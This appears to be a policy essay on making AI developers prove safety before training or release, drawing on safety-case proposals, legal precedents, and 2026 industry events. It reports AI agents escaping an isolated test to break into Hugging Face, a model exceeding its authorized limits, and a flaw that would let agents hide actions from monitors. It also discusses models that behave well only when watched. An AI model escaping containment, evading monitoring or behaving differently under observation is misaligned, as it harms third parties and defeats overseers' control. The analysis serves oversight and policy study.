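Without waiting for governments, a company could publicly promise to slow down if certain rivals did the same, and say what checks it would accept. If the rivals refused, the company would lose little and would have some evidence that it had looked for a safer way. If they accepted, it could no longer say that it was racing only because they were.

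## AI companies: what they must show before going on

An American drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed a similar rule for the most capable AI systems. A regulator would list the main dangers and set an acceptable probability for each. Developers would then have to show that their work kept every risk below its limit, and the regulator would not have to show that anything was dangerous. Some of their example limits are:

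| Danger | Example limit |
|---|---|
| AI helps someone make biological weapons, creating a major threat to global security | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI systems escape human control, which could lead to extinction | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI misinformation seriously threatens national security or democracy | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI concentrates power to an unprecedented degree | 1 in 1,000 |

The lower end of Amodei's 2023 estimate, 10%, is 10,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control. Even that limit is not especially strict, because if losing control killed everyone, it would allow 80,000 expected deaths. If the limit applied to each model rather than to a company's work as a whole, 35 releases with independent risks at that level would carry a total risk of about 1 in 2,900, or 2.8 million expected deaths.

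Nuclear regulators already use limits of this kind. In the United States, a reactor design must keep the expected rate of core damage below once in 10,000 years. But engineers understand a reactor's parts far better than anyone understands how an AI model works internally. Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding as a danger in itself, and quote Feynman's warning about the space shuttle's damaged seals.

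Wasil and colleagues would let developers draw on three kinds of technical evidence: how a model behaves, what happens inside it, and how it was trained. In one behavioral test, a novice trains a model to do a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only how to give answers a novice would believe. In a test of methods for looking inside models, researchers secretly train some models to obey only when watched, and the developers must pick out these models when all the models are behaving identically. Wasil and colleagues conceded that research on what happens inside models had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

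### Inside a safety case

British nuclear companies already have to write safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for AI. Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model for a year to write and run software. It first describes the whole system, including the people and programs that monitor the model, and then makes its main claim, for example that the chance of the system causing a catastrophe during that year is below 1 in 1,000.

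That claim is too vague to check directly, so the company breaks it into sub-claims about particular disasters and gives evidence for each. The figures here are invented:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Chance that it is false and disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will steal the model and misuse it | Outside experts failed to break in | 1 in 10,000 |
| Users can't get decisive help with a weapon of mass destruction | The model failed related tasks, even after extra training | 2 in 10,000 |
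| No copy of the model can escape the company's control | Testers tried to get a copy out and failed | 3 in 10,000 |
| Copies can't do together what one copy can't do alone | Testers repeated their attempts with groups of copies | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total** | | **7 in 10,000** |

The total is below the limit of 10 in 10,000. Adding the figures gives an upper bound even if the failures are connected, unlike multiplying the failure rates of the three factory valves. But the bound covers only the disasters on the list.

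Suppose a reviewer then finds the evidence about escape weak and thinks the risk could be as high as 8 in 10,000. The total rises to 12 in 10,000, and the company is not allowed to go ahead, even though nobody has shown that the model would escape.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a company can make into four types:

- **Inability**: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
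- **Control**: the model might be able to cause one, but the company's safeguards prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness**: the model could cause one despite the safeguards, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference**: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect companies to rely on arguments further down this list as models become more powerful. Inability is the easiest to test, but users may later combine a model with software the testers didn't anticipate. A company that argues from control has to assume that the model and some of its users are doing their best to cause a disaster. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because a model might behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, or it might fail in a rare situation the tests missed. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments by how practical they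 are, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

They also want reviewers to hear a "risk case" against the system, much as Kent wanted a devil's advocate for the colliders. After approval, auditors would keep checking the company's safety argument and withdraw its permission if the argument no longer held.

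### When a test finds nothing

Most of the leading companies' own policies began with tests for dangerous abilities. A company checks whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it can. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025), who works for the campaign group ControlAI, criticizes this approach for reversing the usual burden of proof, since it treats a model as safe until a test shows otherwise. Miotti adds that nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them.

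Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

(10% × 20%) ÷ (10% × 20% + 90%) ≈ 2.2%

This is a real improvement on 10%, but still far above 1 in 100,000. Testing alone could get the probability that low only if the test missed the ability no more than about once in 11,000 times. A model with a dangerous ability won't necessarily cause a catastrophe, but the company would need a separate argument to show that it won't.

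Miotti's criticism applies to only part of a typical policy. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model whose abilities reach the "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development too. So OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are good enough once a test finds a serious danger, but until then it may proceed if its tests find none. A safety case can use the same test as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, provided the company also shows that the test would probably have found the ability if it were there.

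### The party that holds the information

In 1995, a judge made a different argument for moving the burden. France had begun a new series of underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a 1974 case about earlier French tests. The court refused by 12 votes to 3. It had based its 1974 judgment on France's promise to stop testing in the atmosphere, and the majority held that only new tests in the atmosphere could reopen the case.

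Christopher Weeramantry, one of the three dissenters, pointed out in his opinion (International Court of Justice, 1995) that France held the information New Zealand needed. According to New Zealand, France had allowed only three limited scientific visits to Mururoa, one of its two test sites, and none to the other, where it set off the larger explosions. One team reported that the tests had cracked Mururoa's limestone and made part of the surface sink by about a meter. France replied that the tests were safe and that radioactivity on Mururoa was lower than in Paris. But outsiders had no way to tell how many more explosions the atoll could take before it released the radioactive waste inside it.

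Weeramantry thought the court could require New Zealand to prove that there was a danger, or require France to prove that there was none. He thought international law already supported the second approach well enough for the court to use it. But he relied on the first, because he found that New Zealand had produced enough evidence to call for an answer from France. This resembles Arcuri's proposal for sharing the burden of proof, under which opponents must first bring some evidence of serious danger.

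New Zealand would have settled for a ruling that France must carry out an environmental assessment before testing. If France was right that the tests were safe, the assessment would have confirmed it and defeated New Zealand's claim. France would also have had to look for a lower-risk way to reach its goal, because the United Nations guidelines that Weeramantry quoted call for such an assessment to describe practical alternatives and gaps in knowledge.

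In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply his reasoning to AI. They argue that developers should carry the burden of proof because they should fully understand a product's dangers before selling it. They also quote a diplomat from Vanuatu who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when speaking for small island states, at a time when the evidence on climate change was weaker than it is now.

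The argument is weak as a statement of current law. Weeramantry was in the minority and did not base his conclusion on the reversed burden. In 2010 the same court said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues concede that the reversal lacks sufficient international support. Their main legal claim is that governments must take precautions against plausible threats to life, and so must regulate AI. That duty does not directly bind companies.

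The moral argument is stronger. A British court gave a similar reason for putting the burden on employers, who knew what precautions were available. But AI companies often can't explain why a model does what it does, even though they have the test results, training records and incident reports. Publishing everything they know would not fill that gap. They should still carry the burden, because they can run the necessary experiments or decide not to build the model.

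### Scientific agreement and public support

In October 2025, supporters of a ban on superintelligence published a short statement. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The signatories want the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

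This requires more than a safety case does, because a company could satisfy one reviewer while most scientists still disagreed. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Given that disagreement, nobody could claim a consensus that such systems were safe.

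Public support is a separate condition. People might accept that a superintelligence was safe and still oppose it, for example because they didn't want machines making the most important decisions. The condition partly addresses Häggström's complaint that Altman had consulted few of the people he might endanger. But the statement doesn't specify how large a majority would count as strong support, or whether people in every country would need to agree. Those who were outvoted would still bear the danger, as they would after a vote to allow a chemical plant.

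Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to implement such a ban. Training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations would be illegal, and developers would need approval for smaller runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, so the limit would have stopped some systems that already existed in 2025. Inspectors would track the specialized chips that large runs need.

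### Would the demand amount to a ban?

Opponents argue that requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban on very powerful AI systems, because nobody can yet prove one safe. Supporters of the requirement agree that the methods are immature. Clymer and colleagues say that strong safety arguments for very powerful models will probably need new research.

In Addington, the mental hospital case, the Supreme Court rejected a standard of proof that the state might never have met. Developers can likewise argue that if a standard is impossible to meet, the outcome is decided before anyone looks at the evidence.

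The court still required clear and convincing evidence. Wasil and colleagues likewise ask for a risk below a limit rather than certainty. Less capable models could meet that limit with evidence that they are unable to cause a catastrophe, so the rule would stop only systems whose safety nobody could defend. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would place the heaviest demands only on systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He thinks controllable AI tools could provide many of the benefits people want, including better medicine and faster science.

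If he is right, banning the riskiest systems would mean giving up much less than it seems. Otherwise, Sunstein's warning that precaution creates its own risks would carry more weight. Even then, large losses from waiting would be a reason to accept a somewhat larger risk, not to let developers go ahead without evidence.

Another objection is that nobody has defined the standard. Clymer and colleagues use a limit of 1 in 1,000 as an example, which is a hundred times looser than the strictest limits Wasil and colleagues list, and a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" gives no number. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators start with loose guidelines and turn them into firm rules as they learn. British safety law has worked without an exact definition of gross disproportion since 1949, but companies there know that an inspector or a court may disagree with them. A vague standard may do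 little to restrain a company that sets the standard itself and also decides whether it has met it.

A precise risk estimate wouldn't be enough either. Ord and colleagues argued, in the case of particle colliders, that a tiny reported risk offers little reassurance if the argument behind it could easily be wrong.

The most practical objection is that the burden falls only on those who accept it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and they take this as a reason for a treaty that binds every country. They admit that governments don't yet have the will to sign one, and that better algorithms could make it ineffective. A national law would be easier to pass and would stop companies in the same country from using each other as an excuse to go on, but it wouldn't end the race with other countries.

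### Anthropic changes its pledge

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a good example for critics of voluntary rules. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy centers on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

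Under the change, a company that lacked safeguards would have to stop if it were far ahead, but could carry on if the race were close. Anthropic's defenders could say that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But companies are under the most pressure to cut corners when the race is close, so the pledge no longer applies when it is most needed. Miotti had criticized earlier policies for a similar exception, which allowed a company to break its own rules if it thought a competitor was creating too much risk.

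### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but many broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

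The break-in took place between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI, which was running the test, did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

A safety case for the test would have needed to show at least that the agents could not get out, and that OpenAI would quickly notice and stop them if they did. The first claim was false, and the delay suggests that the second was too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed why the company should not rely on isolation alone. OpenAI also began monitoring many more of its models' activities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These responses suggest that OpenAI had trusted the barrier without enough evidence about what would happen if it failed.

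The incident also complicates the usual idea of testing first and deciding later, because the agents did the damage during a test meant to measure how dangerous they were. Clymer and colleagues mostly discuss the decision to deploy a system, though they say their method could also apply to training. After July, it is hard to see why a company should need a good argument before releasing a powerful model but not before testing it.

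### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI paused part of its training in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources into safety work. The pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for the behavior they want. It lasted two weeks for models meant for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, until it had what it called "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would act as its developers intended. The new controls included monitoring, which Help Net Security reports added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

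In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. The company called this goal an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

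This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to train the model, and applies it earlier than a rule about releases would. The guidelines recommend, for example, that developers keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and check whether models can tell they are being tested. But they cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

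The same week, news reports said that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI later named it as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The decision presumably cost OpenAI money, so it is good evidence that the standards can affect what the company sells. However, OpenAI had found a specific problem with this model. A harder test of the burden of proof would be whether the company holds back a model when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for thalidomide in 1960.

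### Who judges the evidence

Most of the people who judge OpenAI's safety cases work for the company. Under the September guidelines, several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the training run. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. An internal advisory group may examine the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

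Individual vetoes are an improvement on the process used the night before the *Challenger* launch, when Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Anyone with a veto can stop a run without persuading the others. But all the veto holders may be under pressure to keep up with competitors, and none of them represents the public.

Outsiders have found problems that OpenAI missed. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

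On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An outside auditor could help with this problem, but the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Governments have passed some binding laws too. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, bans certain uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. It also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to check, before releasing a model, whether it could cause critical harm, and to take reasonable care to prevent that harm. The next year California passed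 a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developer registration begins in November 2026.

None of these laws requires a developer to prove to a regulator that the risk of catastrophe is below a fixed limit before it trains or releases a model. AI companies therefore face a much lighter burden of proof than the makers of a new drug or the operators of a British nuclear plant. Druzin and colleagues complain that the European law does not directly address human extinction.

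### New proposals since October

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, three days after it published the guidelines on safety cases. It had cut off the models' internet access and used teams of agents to look for ways out. The agents found several new flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. In November it described safety cases as part of its new procedures and said it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release.

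By early December OpenAI wanted a common rule for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each time a model was about to cross an agreed level of ability, its developer would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards. To cross the first level, the developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model's actions. Altman and Brockman argued that people might lose control of a model that became too capable for them to understand, even if it did what they intended. They also argued that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

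A shared rule would partly answer the objection that the burden falls only on careful companies. OpenAI said that its pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, though it said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Amodei published proposals for legislation hours before OpenAI published its own proposal.

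OpenAI did not specify how the levels would be enforced or what role governments would play. It suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach the next level. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because those scores come from the company's internal code.
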